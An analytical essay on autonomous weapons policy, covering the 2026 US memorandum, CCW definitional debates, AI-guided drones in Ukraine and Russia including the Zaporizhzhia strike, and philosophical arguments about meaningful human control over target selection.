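On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The original directive had to be renewed or confirmed within five years. The memorandum does not mention homing munitions or propose new definitions. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, and its general policy includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

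Critics objected to the speed and to that general policy. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, sent the defence secretary six questions a week later. Gallego (2026) argued that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on friendly troops or civilians, and that allied countries might respond by closing their bases and airspace to American forces. He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. This is a practical concern for any weapon with a seeker, since decoys and noise-makers have misled seekers since 1943. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the civil liberties group EPIC, said the memorandum paid only "lip service" to constitutional rights.

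Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that he trusted the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons, though he also thought Congress should put the human role in decisions about force into law. A Senate defence bill would partly do this by forbidding the military to plan attacks with AI without incorporating "appropriate levels of human judgment". That phrase comes from a directive, and neither the directive nor the bill defines it.

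Other proposals concern the definitions. Just Security asked the Pentagon to explain how closely bound the members of a specific target group must be, and whether the group still exists after they scatter. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argued that software that combines sensor data and chooses targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Under the existing definitions, the missiles used at Minab would have been semi-autonomous, and the software that helped put the school on a target list would probably not have been a weapon system.

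The Pentagon's own descriptions of its policy do not make the classification clearer. An official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require this. It defines a class of weapons that attack without further human input and sets out how to get one approved. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the department's unpublished targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, says the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

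No revised directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so it is not known whether the department has finished one or kept the homing clause and the rule about types of target. Meanwhile, the department has gone ahead with organisational changes before publishing a revised policy. A memo of 30 November set out the next steps towards an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

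If the update keeps the homing clause, the classification of most existing missiles won't change. If it lets a type of target count as a specific target group, the Harpy would be classified as semi-autonomous without any change to its hardware, and weapons that search wide areas could enter service without senior review.

### Which old weapons a Geneva definition would cover

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that states at the CCW talks have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. This is in large part because any definition would determine which existing missiles, mines and defensive guns a new agreement covers, and governments consider how it would affect the weapons they already hold.

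Several governments preferred definitions that no weapon in service could meet. In 2016 France described autonomous weapons as systems that did not yet exist and that would operate with no human supervision. British doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for machines able to understand a commander's broader intent. In 2018 China proposed that a weapon must have five features to count as autonomous, including that nobody can stop it once it has started and that it learns in ways people do not expect. A fire-and-forget missile cannot be stopped after launch, but it does not learn in this way, so it falls outside China's definition.

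Russia reached the same result differently, by describing an autonomous weapon as an unmanned device "other than ordnance". This excludes missiles, torpedoes and mines, however they find their targets. Russia also argued that existing highly automated systems should not face special restrictions, because their automation makes them more selective. This is close to the weaker form of the argument from precedent. The United States made a related argument in 2018, citing munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves as an example of autonomy that protects civilians.

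The Netherlands proposed defining an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets matching set criteria after a person has deployed it knowing that nobody can stop the attack. The Harpy fits this definition, and a Harpoon on a long bearing-only shot arguably does too. A Harop does not fit as long as its data link works. The ICRC's definition, which depends on what a weapon can do, covers more existing weapons.

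Governments disagree about how to define autonomous weapons partly because they expect different regulations to follow. Those that expect a ban want a narrow definition so that they can keep the weapons they already own, while those that expect rules on use can accept a broad one because the weapons it covers might already comply.

In 2023 the CCW states told their expert group to draft the elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding, and to report to the Review Conference in 2026. The chair's 2025 draft characterised autonomous weapons as combinations of weapons and technology that can identify "and/or" select a target, and engage it, without human intervention in those tasks.

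Read literally, this wording includes a missile that locks on after launch, because its seeker identifies a ship and the missile attacks it without human intervention. A government that wants to exclude such missiles can reply that the pilot or captain identified and selected the target before firing, and that the seeker is only finding it again. The word "or" makes that reply harder to defend, since a machine that identifies and engages a target is covered even if a person selected it. A later version without "or" would exclude many more missiles.

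Mines are also hard to classify. A contact mine does not identify targets, because anything heavy enough will set it off. A mine triggered by the sound of a certain kind of ship does identify targets in a simple way, and an encapsulated torpedo mine does so more clearly. Landmines already have their own protocol under the CCW, which gives states a reason to deal with them under that protocol, but it does not cover anti-ship mines at sea.

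The draft proposed to prohibit only those weapons inside the characterisation that cannot be used lawfully, and to require limits on the rest, such as on the types of target and the duration and area of an attack. These limits resemble the one-hour rule of 1907 and the self-destruct distance on a Brimstone. A Harpoon fired at a tracked ship would easily meet most of them.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

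The Review Conference met from 16 to 21 November 2026 and agreed on a two-year mandate to develop an instrument. It left open whether the instrument will be a treaty that binds the states that join it or a non-binding political document.

This fell short of what supporters of a treaty wanted. The United Nations had set 2026 as the target for a legally binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. Austria, Mexico, Brazil and many other states had called for binding rules. In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, made a joint statement to the expert group that The Cove, an Australian army journal, describes as a call for meaningful human control.

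Russia has long held that existing law is enough and has opposed a binding instrument. The United States has also argued that existing law covers these weapons, and has preferred non-binding measures. It voted for General Assembly resolutions on the subject in 2023 and 2024, but joined Russia in voting against one in 2025. Supporters and opponents of a binding instrument can both accept a mandate that leaves the legal question open without changing their positions.

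The CCW works by consensus, so any state can block a text. The United States and Russia have large stocks of homing missiles, and several other parties, including India, China, South Korea and Turkey, have bought the Harpy. A text that threatened those weapons would have little chance of adoption. Negotiators will probably either write a characterisation that excludes homing missiles, as the American directive does with its clause on tactics, or include them under limits that the states that own them think they already meet.

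## Drones that finish an attack without a radio link

In his ChinaTalk interview, Horowitz moved directly from the radar-homing missiles of the 1980s to small drones in Ukraine that finish an attack after jamming cuts them off from their pilots. In one of the two designs of these drones, an operator marks an object on a screen and the drone follows it. In the other, the drone searches an area and attacks whatever its image recognition classifies as a target.

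### Why jamming led to drones that guide themselves

A first-person-view (FPV) drone carries a small explosive charge, and a pilot flies it into the target while watching live video. The video and the pilot's commands travel by radio, and a jammer can drown out either or both. Troops on both sides of the war in Ukraine put jammers in trenches and on ordinary vehicles, so pilots often lose contact with the drone just before it reaches the target. According to The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that most FPV units were hitting their targets only 30 to 50 per cent of the time, and some new pilots only 10 per cent, mainly because of jamming. He predicted that AI guidance would raise the rate to about 80 per cent.

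Links also fail without jamming, because hills and the curve of the Earth block radio signals. The Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine uses at longer ranges, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal. It sometimes loses the satellite when it dives steeply, according to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, which relays a Business Insider interview with an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment.

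One remedy for jamming is to connect the drone to its pilot by an optical fibre, which a jammer cannot affect. But the fibre can be cut, as Horowitz notes, and each pilot can fly only one such drone at a time. The other is to let software steer during the part of the flight when the link is likely to fail. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, reports that large-scale use of such guidance began in 2025 for short-range drones and in 2026 for longer-range ones.

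### When an operator marks the target

The pilot flies the drone until the target appears on the video, then marks it. The software then finds the marked object in each new video frame and steers towards it. The TFL-1, a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law that fits on many kinds of drone, works this way. If the link fails, the drone continues to the object the pilot marked. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* notes that drones with machine-learning functions still need an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

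The lag between marking the target and hitting it is short. The Hornet cruises at 99 kilometres an hour, according to StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2026). At that speed it covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, during which a person can walk 25 metres. If the operator marked the target from two kilometres away, the drone would need 73 seconds, about as long as the artillery shell in the earlier example, but unlike the shell, the drone would follow a lorry that drove off.

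The operator can steer the drone away only while the radio link works, so enemy jamming partly determines how long the operator can call off the attack. The closest older weapon is a wire-guided torpedo whose wire has broken. The drone operator has the advantage of having seen the target, whereas a submarine crew has usually only heard it.

A tracker of this kind does not need to recognise what it is following, so if an operator mistakes an ambulance for a tank, the tracker cannot correct the mistake. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters about a strike 20 kilometres away that he could not have made without extra guidance. The report states only that the target "appeared to be a Russian tank".

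The tracker can also lose its target, for example behind smoke or trees. Some systems can find a lost target again. A lorry moving at 10 metres per second that is hidden for ten seconds can reappear up to 100 metres away. If another lorry is closer to the target's predicted position, the drone may attack that lorry, which nobody marked.

### Hit rates and scale of use

The Fourth Law's chief executive told UNITED24 Media in *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They're Already Winning* that the TFL-1 made strikes two to four times as effective and added 10 per cent to the cost. If "effective" means the share of drones that hit, only pilots who start at 25 per cent or less can improve fourfold, and a unit that already hits half the time can at most double its rate. Breaking Defense (2025) gave a factor of three or four. It reported that only about 0.5 per cent of Ukraine's drones had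 AI guidance at the time, and that Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, thought the armed forces wanted at least half of the drones they bought in 2025 to have it.

A trial that Ukraine reported in September 2026 provides better evidence. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* calls it the first large test of such guidance with one scenario and clear criteria. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot kept his hands off the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass, which six of the seven achieved.

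A drone that hits only half the time would pass this test half the time, so a pass is weak evidence about any single product. But if all seven were that poor, the chance of six or more passing would be only about 6 per cent, so as a group they are probably better than that. The pass mark was based on hits on the right vehicle, not on how often a drone would pick a wrong one in traffic.

Each side has found this design in the other's drones. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* reports that the commander of the Birds of Magyar, a Ukrainian battalion, took apart a Russian FPV drone that jamming had brought down in the Kherson region before it could lock on. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video that Russians intercepted from a Ukrainian drone, which locks on and continues after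 losing its signal.

Numbers for the whole war are less reliable. The Ukrainian ministry says successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold in the first part of 2026, but gives no starting figure. In *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, Rozouvan (2026) reports for the defence publisher Janes that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, about 110 a day, and that most of the strikes involved AI guidance and targeting. Both of Rozouvan's claims come from a single unnamed defence source.

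It is unclear whether people or the Hornets themselves chose the targets. Janes's reference work describes a system that can detect, track and engage targets by itself, while RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, says Ukraine's drones of this class home in on targets semi-autonomously. The Bumblebee, a smaller drone from the same maker, can work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). The ministry says a human still decides on each strike. That is evidence of Ukraine's policy, but not of what happened in a particular attack. РБК-Украина's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026) reports that troops will decide when to use automatic guidance.

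A drone can also be called "autonomous" when it doesn't choose its target but only follows a stored route to a fixed one, such as a refinery, as a Tomahawk cruise missile does. Janes cites a Russian security source as saying that most Ukrainian drones striking Russia fly pre-programmed routes, and that operators actively control some of those sent against valuable targets.

In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine hid drones in lorries near Russian air bases and reported hitting 41 aircraft. According to Dnes.bg, Ukraine said that drones which lost their signal continued along planned routes, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected their targets. People had chosen the bases and knew that bombers were parked there, so the attack was more like dropping sensor-fuzed bombs on a known column of tanks than searching unknown ground.

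### When the drone searches for a target

Horowitz describes a munition that flies to an area and runs an image classifier, software that sorts pictures into categories. The munition attacks the first object the classifier labels a Russian tank. The people who launch it choose the area and the class of target. The closest older weapon is the Harpy, which searches an area for radars and attacks one it finds.

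An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to guide such drones to the right area before the drones start searching. He warns that if a drone flew 200 kilometres on its own, an error could make it a danger to friendly troops or civilians.

The best-known candidate is the Russian V2U. After examining captured examples, Ukraine's military intelligence said in June 2025 that the drone could search for and select targets by itself. Serhii Flash, who follows Russian drones on Telegram, estimated that it flew 30 to 50 sorties a day across three parts of the front, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*. He also reported that on 24 May seven V2Us circled above the village of Velykyi Burluk and then dived at cars and people in its marketplace.

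The examination shows what the V2U carries, but not whether a person or its software chose to attack the market. Operators can also fly the drone manually over a Ukrainian mobile network, so they may have chosen the target themselves. If the software chose it, the software may have mistaken civilian cars for military ones, or its developers may have trained it to attack cars. Calibre Defence says it is unclear what the software was trained to attack.

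CSIS assesses the V2U drone twice in the same paper. It first says that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can do everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike, though the V2U comes closest. It later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. A drone that cannot do all of this can still select and attack targets without an operator, which is all the US definition of an autonomous weapon requires.

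### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, hit the wall of a nearby building and killed a 19-year-old student and two men in their forties. The New York Times investigated the attack in August, and Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* describes the findings in detail.

Ukrainian commanders and the specialists who examined the wreckage concluded that operators had sent the drone to that station, where its software chose the exact target, probably the propane tanks. Times journalists saw two similar drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks. Each contained a small Nvidia computer, and Nvidia confirmed that the device in the photographs was its product.

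The drones had no antennas for remote control, but that alone proves little, because a drone on a pre-programmed route does not need them either. The stronger evidence was an unencrypted module containing readable code and pictures of the terrain. Ukrainian experts said the code showed training to recognise and attack certain objects, including propane tanks. Bondar said this would be the first documented case of civilians killed by a Russian drone with such a system, if the findings were confirmed. The examiners worked for, or with, one side in the war. Before the Times report, TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* had noted that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed which chip such a drone contained.

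Even if every detail is right, people chose the petrol station and left the software to select what to hit there. Much of the responsibility for attacking a petrol station in a city therefore lies with those who sent the drone. A pilot following the same orders might have killed the same people, but would have seen them. Markus Reisner, an Austrian colonel quoted in *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, points out that a human pilot can hesitate or change his mind at the last moment, while a model will react to a pattern it recognises, whoever is standing nearby.

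People also chose the search area in a Swedish drone test reported in September 2026. The drone selected the target but depended on a map that a human had drawn, according to *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026).

| Question | Operator marks the target | Drone searches an area |
|---|---|---|
| What did the person choose? | One object seen on video | An area and a target class |
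| How long was the lag? | Usually seconds after marking | Up to the whole flight |
| Was recall possible? | Until the link failed | Only with a working link and someone watching |
| What did the weapon settle? | Its path, and which object in each picture was the marked one | What to attack, and whether to attack at all |
| What limits applied? | The operator's own look at the target | The search area, the flight time and the classes in the software |
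| What failed, or could fail? | The tracker could shift to another object | The classifier could accept a civilian object |
| Which older weapon is closest? | A wire-guided torpedo after its wire breaks | The Harpy |

### What a learned classifier changes

The Mark 24 torpedo of 1943 followed a fixed rule about sound and depth. Engineers had written the rule, so they could predict its mistakes, such as an attack on a friendly submarine. Similarly, anyone who knows an infrared sensor's fixed threshold can list the warm objects that would exceed it.

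Developers train an image classifier instead of writing such a rule for it. They give it thousands of pictures with labels such as "military truck", and a training program adjusts its internal values until its outputs match the labels. They then estimate how it will behave by testing it on pictures they kept out of training.

Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes on 300 test pictures of tractors. Its true error rate on such pictures could still be as high as one per cent, because a classifier with that rate would make no mistakes on 300 pictures about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That limit does not apply to tractors unlike those in the test, such as one in snow or one with a steel cage welded over it. Developers can add pictures of these to the test, but only for situations they think of.

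*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators could read the recognition code in the module from Zaporizhzhia. A list of target classes shows what the developers wanted the drone to attack, but not which other objects it would mistake for a propane tank. One Ukrainian expert told the Times that the developers had trained the system in virtual reality, which makes its behaviour in a real street even harder to predict. Residents have begun to hang plastic sheets over gas tanks to hide their shape, but it is not known whether this works.

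Ukraine has an unusually large stock of real pictures. OBOZ.UA's *Украина расширяет применение ИИ на фронте* reports that the defence ministry has opened a collection of five million labelled battlefield frames to Ukrainian companies, and that a recognition system finds 70 per cent of enemy equipment in video. That figure reflects how much equipment the system misses, but it doesn't measure how often the system mistakes something else for enemy equipment.

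Mistaking a civilian vehicle for a military one can matter more when a drone searches for its own target than when an operator marks one. Suppose a road has 200 vehicles, two of them military. A classifier that detects 70 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly accepts one per cent of the others would on average accept 1.4 military vehicles and about two civilian ones, so more than half of the vehicles it accepted would be civilian. When an operator marks a single lorry that he has identified, the other 199 vehicles matter only if the tracker loses the lorry.

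Calibre Defence thinks a drone could recognise tanks and howitzers quite easily, because little else looks like them. But both armies now move many of their troops in civilian vehicles, which a drone could hardly identify as military unless it saw uniformed soldiers getting in.

### Whether better recognition means fewer wrong hits

Horowitz replies that the older weapons could not recognise their surroundings. A radar-homing missile attacks a transmitter, even one on the roof of a school, and armed forces have accepted that since the 1980s. The Harpoon that killed a sailor on the Jag Vivek could not distinguish a freighter from a hulk. A missile with a camera and a good classifier might have turned away. Horowitz also compares the drone with a tired 18-year-old soldier, and argues that the drone is the better weapon if it hits a given target more reliably.

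Better target recognition makes attacks safer only if users do not widen the search enough to cancel the gain. In the same search area, a classifier that wrongly accepts one ship in 100 makes a hundredth as many false matches as a simple seeker that accepts every ship. But a commander who trusts the classifier may use it to search an area 100 times as large, which would raise the expected number of false matches back to that of the simple seeker in the original area.

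It also has to be better where people use it. Horowitz expects armed forces to insist on this, since soldiers' lives depend on weapons that work. That gives them a strong reason to avoid misses and attacks on their own side, but it protects strangers at a petrol station less. None of the published hit rates for these drones includes a count of wrong hits.

### Which design the fire-and-forget precedent covers

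States accepted fire-and-forget missiles on the understanding that a person picks the target and the missile then homes in on it and cannot be recalled. A drone that follows a marked object fits that description. In one respect it fits better, because the operator has usually seen the target on video less than a minute before impact, while a fighter pilot may have seen only a symbol on a radar screen. Under the US directive, such a drone would be semi-autonomous. Someone who accepts the missiles has little reason to object to the drone merely because it finishes the attack on its own.

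The precedent doesn't cover a drone that could switch from the marked object to another. A rule could deal with this by requiring the drone to abort if it loses the target for more than a second or two, although commanders would lose some attacks.

The precedent does not cover a drone that searches for a target class, because nobody has picked the target it homes on. Supporters of such a drone have to rely on the Harpy, the encapsulated torpedo mine and Brimstone's area mode, but few states bought these weapons or their owners restricted them. The Zaporizhzhia drone falls between the two designs if people did choose the station. A drone such as the Bumblebee can work with or without a pilot, so the precedent may cover some of its attacks but not others.

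## Is machine target selection different in kind or in degree?

Premise 2 of the argument from precedent is that a weapon that selects its own targets differs from older weapons only in degree. The Harpoon gives this some support, because an attack on a particular ship gradually becomes an attack on any ship of that kind as the crew's report gets older.

A difference is one of degree if it disappears as the lag gets shorter, the search area smaller or the seeker more accurate, and one of kind if it remains however far those changes go. The answer affects policy, because limits on time and area can deal with a difference of degree, while a difference in kind might call for a ban.

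### The 2014 standard and the weapons it would exclude

In May 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control proposed three minimum conditions for meaningful human control. People would need a full view of the target area and a quick way to abort the attack. They would also need to take an active mental part in the attack, with enough time to consider the target, the need to attack it and the harm that might follow.

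Few of the older weapons would meet a standard that requires a person to see the target, have time to consider the attack and be able to stop it. A howitzer crew cannot see the target or stop the shell, and crews who fired early Tomahawks could not see the target or stop the missile. A fighter pilot often lacks time to consider an attack because she may have only seconds to decide. The laser-guided Brimstone comes closest, since a person watches the target until impact and can move the beam away.

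Scharre writes that a strict reading of the standard would ban virtually every weapon since the catapult, and that it is hard to take seriously as a minimum when nobody objects to the weapons it excludes. Horowitz and Scharre add that if control in this sense has hardly ever existed in war, the standard cannot show what is new about autonomy. A longbow and a Harpy both fail it, so it cannot show how they differ. This second point is better because it does not depend on what governments are willing to give up.

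Article 36, the British campaign group that introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, had asked only for adequate information about the target area. Horowitz and Scharre prefer this wording and propose three conditions of their own:

- operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon
- they know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that the attack is lawful
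- engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained its operators, so that people can control its use effectively.

They argue that fire-and-forget missiles meet these conditions because trained operators understand how a missile will behave and what its limits are. But someone who simply presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light comes on has no meaningful control, because he knows nothing about what he is attacking.

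None of the three conditions requires a person to select the individual target. A crew that studies the weapon and the area before launching a Harpy over an empty desert could arguably meet all of them. Supervised defensive systems like the Phalanx have also selected targets for decades without serious doubts about their legality, and Horowitz and Scharre count at least 30 countries that have such systems.

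The strongest case for continuity is that a strict standard would rule out the howitzer as well as the Harpy, while a looser one can allow both. The Harpoon shows how gradual the change between them can be, because its crew's target report goes out of date little by little. Horowitz still reasons this way when he compares drones with the radar-homing missiles of the 1980s.

### Where Scharre draws the line

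Scharre rejects the committee's standard, but he still thinks autonomous weapons can be distinguished from existing ones. Like the US directive, he bases the distinction on who selects the specific target or group of targets. He believes the legal, moral and military concerns arise when people hand this task to a machine.

He therefore supports premise 1, that people have long used weapons they cannot recall, but rejects premise 2. Cook (2019), a US Air Force lawyer, takes the same position in *Taming Killer Robots*. Cook repeats the points about the rock and the catapult, yet calls autonomous weapons a fundamental departure from all earlier weapons. He remarks that nuclear weapons "do not launch themselves". The people who made the catapult comparison do not necessarily accept it as a defence of autonomous weapons. It shows only that attacking without a clear view or a means of recall is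 not new.

Scharre considers drawing the line at complexity instead, so that only machines with something like human reasoning would count as autonomous. He accepts that complex machines are harder to understand and their failures harder to foresee. But people tend to stop saying a task requires intelligence once a machine can do it, as happened with chess, so the threshold might keep rising. Simple machines can also do serious harm, as the Patriot missile system did in 2003.

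Drawing the line at target selection puts the crude Harpy on one side and a far more sophisticated missile, aimed at a ship that a person has chosen, on the other. That division is odd unless selection matters in itself, and Scharre says more in his article about where the line lies than about why it matters.

### What acceptance proves

Horowitz and Scharre say that states are unlikely to adopt a definition that rules out uncontroversial weapons. This prediction is probably correct, but it does not show that states would be right to refuse. In 1950 nobody could have persuaded the major armies to give up anti-personnel mines, which most states later banned. Their refusal would have been good evidence that a ban was unworkable at the time, but no evidence that laying mines was right.

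The argument from precedent can also run backwards. These three statements cannot all be true:

1. The older weapons are acceptable.
2. Autonomous weapons do not differ from them in any way that matters.
3. Autonomous weapons are unacceptable.

Logic does not determine which one to give up. A supporter of autonomous weapons rejects the third and Scharre rejects the second, but someone else might reject the first. A person who learns that an autonomous weapon is morally no different from the long-delay bombs that fell on Oranienburg may reasonably think worse of both.

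To rule this out, the supporter has to be more confident that the older weapons are acceptable than the critic is that the new ones are not. That confidence is easy to justify for a shell aimed at a tank that an observer is watching, but harder for the encapsulated torpedo mine, which few people outside navies ever considered. Acceptance is better evidence when somebody has examined the weapon first, as the negotiators in Dublin did when they exempted certain sensor-fuzed shells from the ban on cluster munitions.

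Some critics deny that states ever accepted weapons outside human control. They argue, as Horowitz and Scharre report, that human control was always an implicit requirement of the law, and that nobody wrote it down because force could not be used without it. The Harpy and the torpedo mine are hard to reconcile with this view, since both were in service before the Geneva talks began. Its defenders would have to say that governments overlooked these weapons, which is possible because there were so few.

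States may also come to accept a weapon because they use it, in which case their acceptance is not an independent judgement of the weapon. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, Bode and Huelss (2022) define norms broadly as standards of appropriateness. They argue that what armed forces do with new technology sets precedents outside formal negotiations, often without creating law. For example, access to armed drones seems to have made targeted killing look acceptable to some states. If they are right, each use of a weapon like the Harpy makes the next use easier to defend, whether or not anyone has found a good reason for it.

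This makes acceptance weaker evidence, but it helps explain why the argument from precedent persuades people. Bode and Huelss warn that autonomous weapons could become an accomplished fact while diplomats are still discussing them. However, practice does not always come before regulation, since states regulated submarines and chemical weapons after using them but banned blinding lasers before the lasers were fully operational.

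### Not knowing what the weapon will strike

Boulanin and colleagues wrote their 2020 report for the ICRC and SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, but the views in it are their own. They object mainly that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know which object it will strike, when or where. They call this "fundamentally different" from the use of other weapons, whose users choose the target, time and place, even if the confusion of war leaves some doubt about the result.

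This contrast is less clear with older weapons. The crews who dropped long-delay bombs did not know when they would explode, and a U-boat commander who fired a T5 could not be sure which ship it would hit. The user of a Harpy does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where, but neither did the crew that laid a CAPTOR mine.

The crew that fires a weapon also knows more about what it will hit when the search area is smaller. A missile that arrives two minutes after a ship was last sighted usually has no other ship within reach, so its crew knows very well what it will hit. Boulanin and colleagues themselves say that more time and a larger area generally make the consequences less predictable. Judged by whether it shrinks as time and area shrink, the difference is one of degree, and "fundamentally" is too strong.

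Even so, it has serious legal consequences. Boulanin and colleagues hold that an attack begins when the user activates the weapon, because from then on everything in the area that fits its target description is in danger, whether or not the sensor has found it. The user therefore has to judge the whole area and period in advance. For a howitzer crew that means one spot and a minute or two of flight, while for a Harpy crew it means a large area and several hours.

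Not knowing which specific target a weapon will strike matters more for some classes of target than for others. Naval vessels and incoming missiles are military by nature, whereas a bridge becomes a lawful target only through its use or location, and can stop being one. Someone who lays a torpedo mine for submarines may not know which submarine it will attack, but can be fairly sure it will be a military one. Being sure of the target class does not reduce the risk to a civilian object next to the target, such as a clinic beside a radar.

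### One judgement for many unseen cases

The law of war requires an attacker to judge whether destroying an object would, in the circumstances at the time, bring a definite military advantage, and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Boulanin and colleagues argue that nobody can reduce such judgements to numbers, yet an autonomous weapon acts on technical signs that people programmed beforehand. Its user makes one judgement, for example that the radars in a valley are worth destroying, and the weapon applies it to every radar it finds.

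Suppose this judgement is correct for 99 radars in 100. If it covers a single radar, the chance of a wrongful attack is 1 per cent, but if it covers 50 and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

The best reply is that commanders have always made decisions that cover unseen cases. Horowitz and Scharre point out that a senior commander who sets the rules of engagement already exercises a form of control. An order to sink any enemy submarine in a certain zone covers boats that nobody has sighted. But a captain who carries out that order can see that a submarine has surfaced and its crew is surrendering, whereas with an autonomous weapon nobody checks the target between the general order and the particular attack.

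That second look is the best reason to care about who selects the target, because the person selecting it may notice something that whoever gave the order did not foresee. People can fail to use this opportunity, as those who approved the target at Minab did. A person can also select a target without a second look, as when a howitzer crew uses radar coordinates to choose a place to fire at without seeing what is there.

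Article 36 accepts that one attack can include several objects, but argues that control stops being meaningful when a system carries out multiple attacks that each need their own consideration. Four tanks together in a field may need only one judgement, while 40 vehicles spread across a province probably need many. The difference is again one of degree, but a fairly natural place to draw the line is where the facts that matter to the judgement begin to vary from one target to the next.

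### Behaviour that is hard to predict

Learned recognition systems can make mistakes that no person would. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini mention tests in which such systems mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. They conclude that a machine could match soldiers on average and still fail disastrously where any soldier would have seen the problem.

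Older weapons are unpredictable too. A gunner can't predict exactly where a shell will land, but artillery officers have measured how shells scatter, so a commander can estimate the risk. A weapon is harder to justify, however it works, if nobody has measured its errors in the conditions where it will be used. People are also hard to predict. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who suggested that machines free of fear and anger might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers, though he thought the recognition problems daunting.

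A weapon that selects its own targets can be more predictable than one that does not. The Harpy selects its own targets, but it responds to radar signals in a fairly simple way. A drone with a learned tracker may behave unpredictably even when it is following a lorry that an operator has marked. A rule against unpredictable weapons could therefore allow the Harpy and forbid the drone, while Scharre's line would do the reverse.

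The philosopher Robert Sparrow has tried to combine the two ideas. Amoroso and Tamburrini quote his definition of an autonomous weapon as one that can choose targets without human oversight and is complex enough that, even when it works perfectly, there is some uncertainty about what it will attack and why. They find the definition appealing but hard to apply, because it includes no way to measure complexity.

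### One order that starts many attacks

Horowitz and Scharre recognise that a malfunctioning autonomous weapon could, in theory, attack a large number of wrong targets. Suppose that a commander sends out 100 drones, each with a one per cent chance of attacking a wrong target. The expected number of wrongful attacks is one. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is about one in 13 million. But if the errors come from a shared software fault that has a one per cent chance of appearing and would make every drone attack a wrong target, the expected number is still one, and the chance of 100 wrongful attacks is one in 100.

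Shared errors already occur in artillery. If a battery has its own position wrong, every shell misses in the same direction. But those shells all fall in one area, and an observer who sees the first one land in the wrong place can stop the crew from firing more. Drones that share a fault could make the same mistake in a hundred different places with nobody watching.

Cook also fears that weapons on opposing sides could set each other off faster than anyone could intervene. Cook compares this to 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent in minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission blamed an automated sale that took 20 minutes instead of several hours and set off other trading programs, though other agencies blamed a trader who had manipulated those programs.

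None of the older weapons is a close precedent for that. Still, the danger falls as fewer weapons are released on one order, and it disappears if there is only one, so commanders could reduce it by limiting that number.

### Respect for the person attacked

The remaining objection would apply even to a single accurate weapon in a small area. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, argues that killing by autonomous weapons fails to respect the humanity of the enemy. Amoroso and Tamburrini set out his reasoning, which develops ideas from the philosopher Thomas Nagel:

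1. Even in war, people must acknowledge the personhood of those with whom they interact.
2. A decision to kill someone must be compatible with that relationship.
3. When an autonomous weapon launches an attack, nobody has made a decision about the life of the person it attacks.
4. The attack is therefore disrespectful, even if it is accurate and the target is an enemy soldier.

Sparrow grants that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit, and his objection does not depend on the weapon making mistakes. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* uses Sparrow's argument to respond to Scharre. It accepts Scharre's point that autonomous weapons do not kill in a fundamentally different way from the weapons soldiers are already allowed to use, but argues that the issue is what moral agents owe each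 other.

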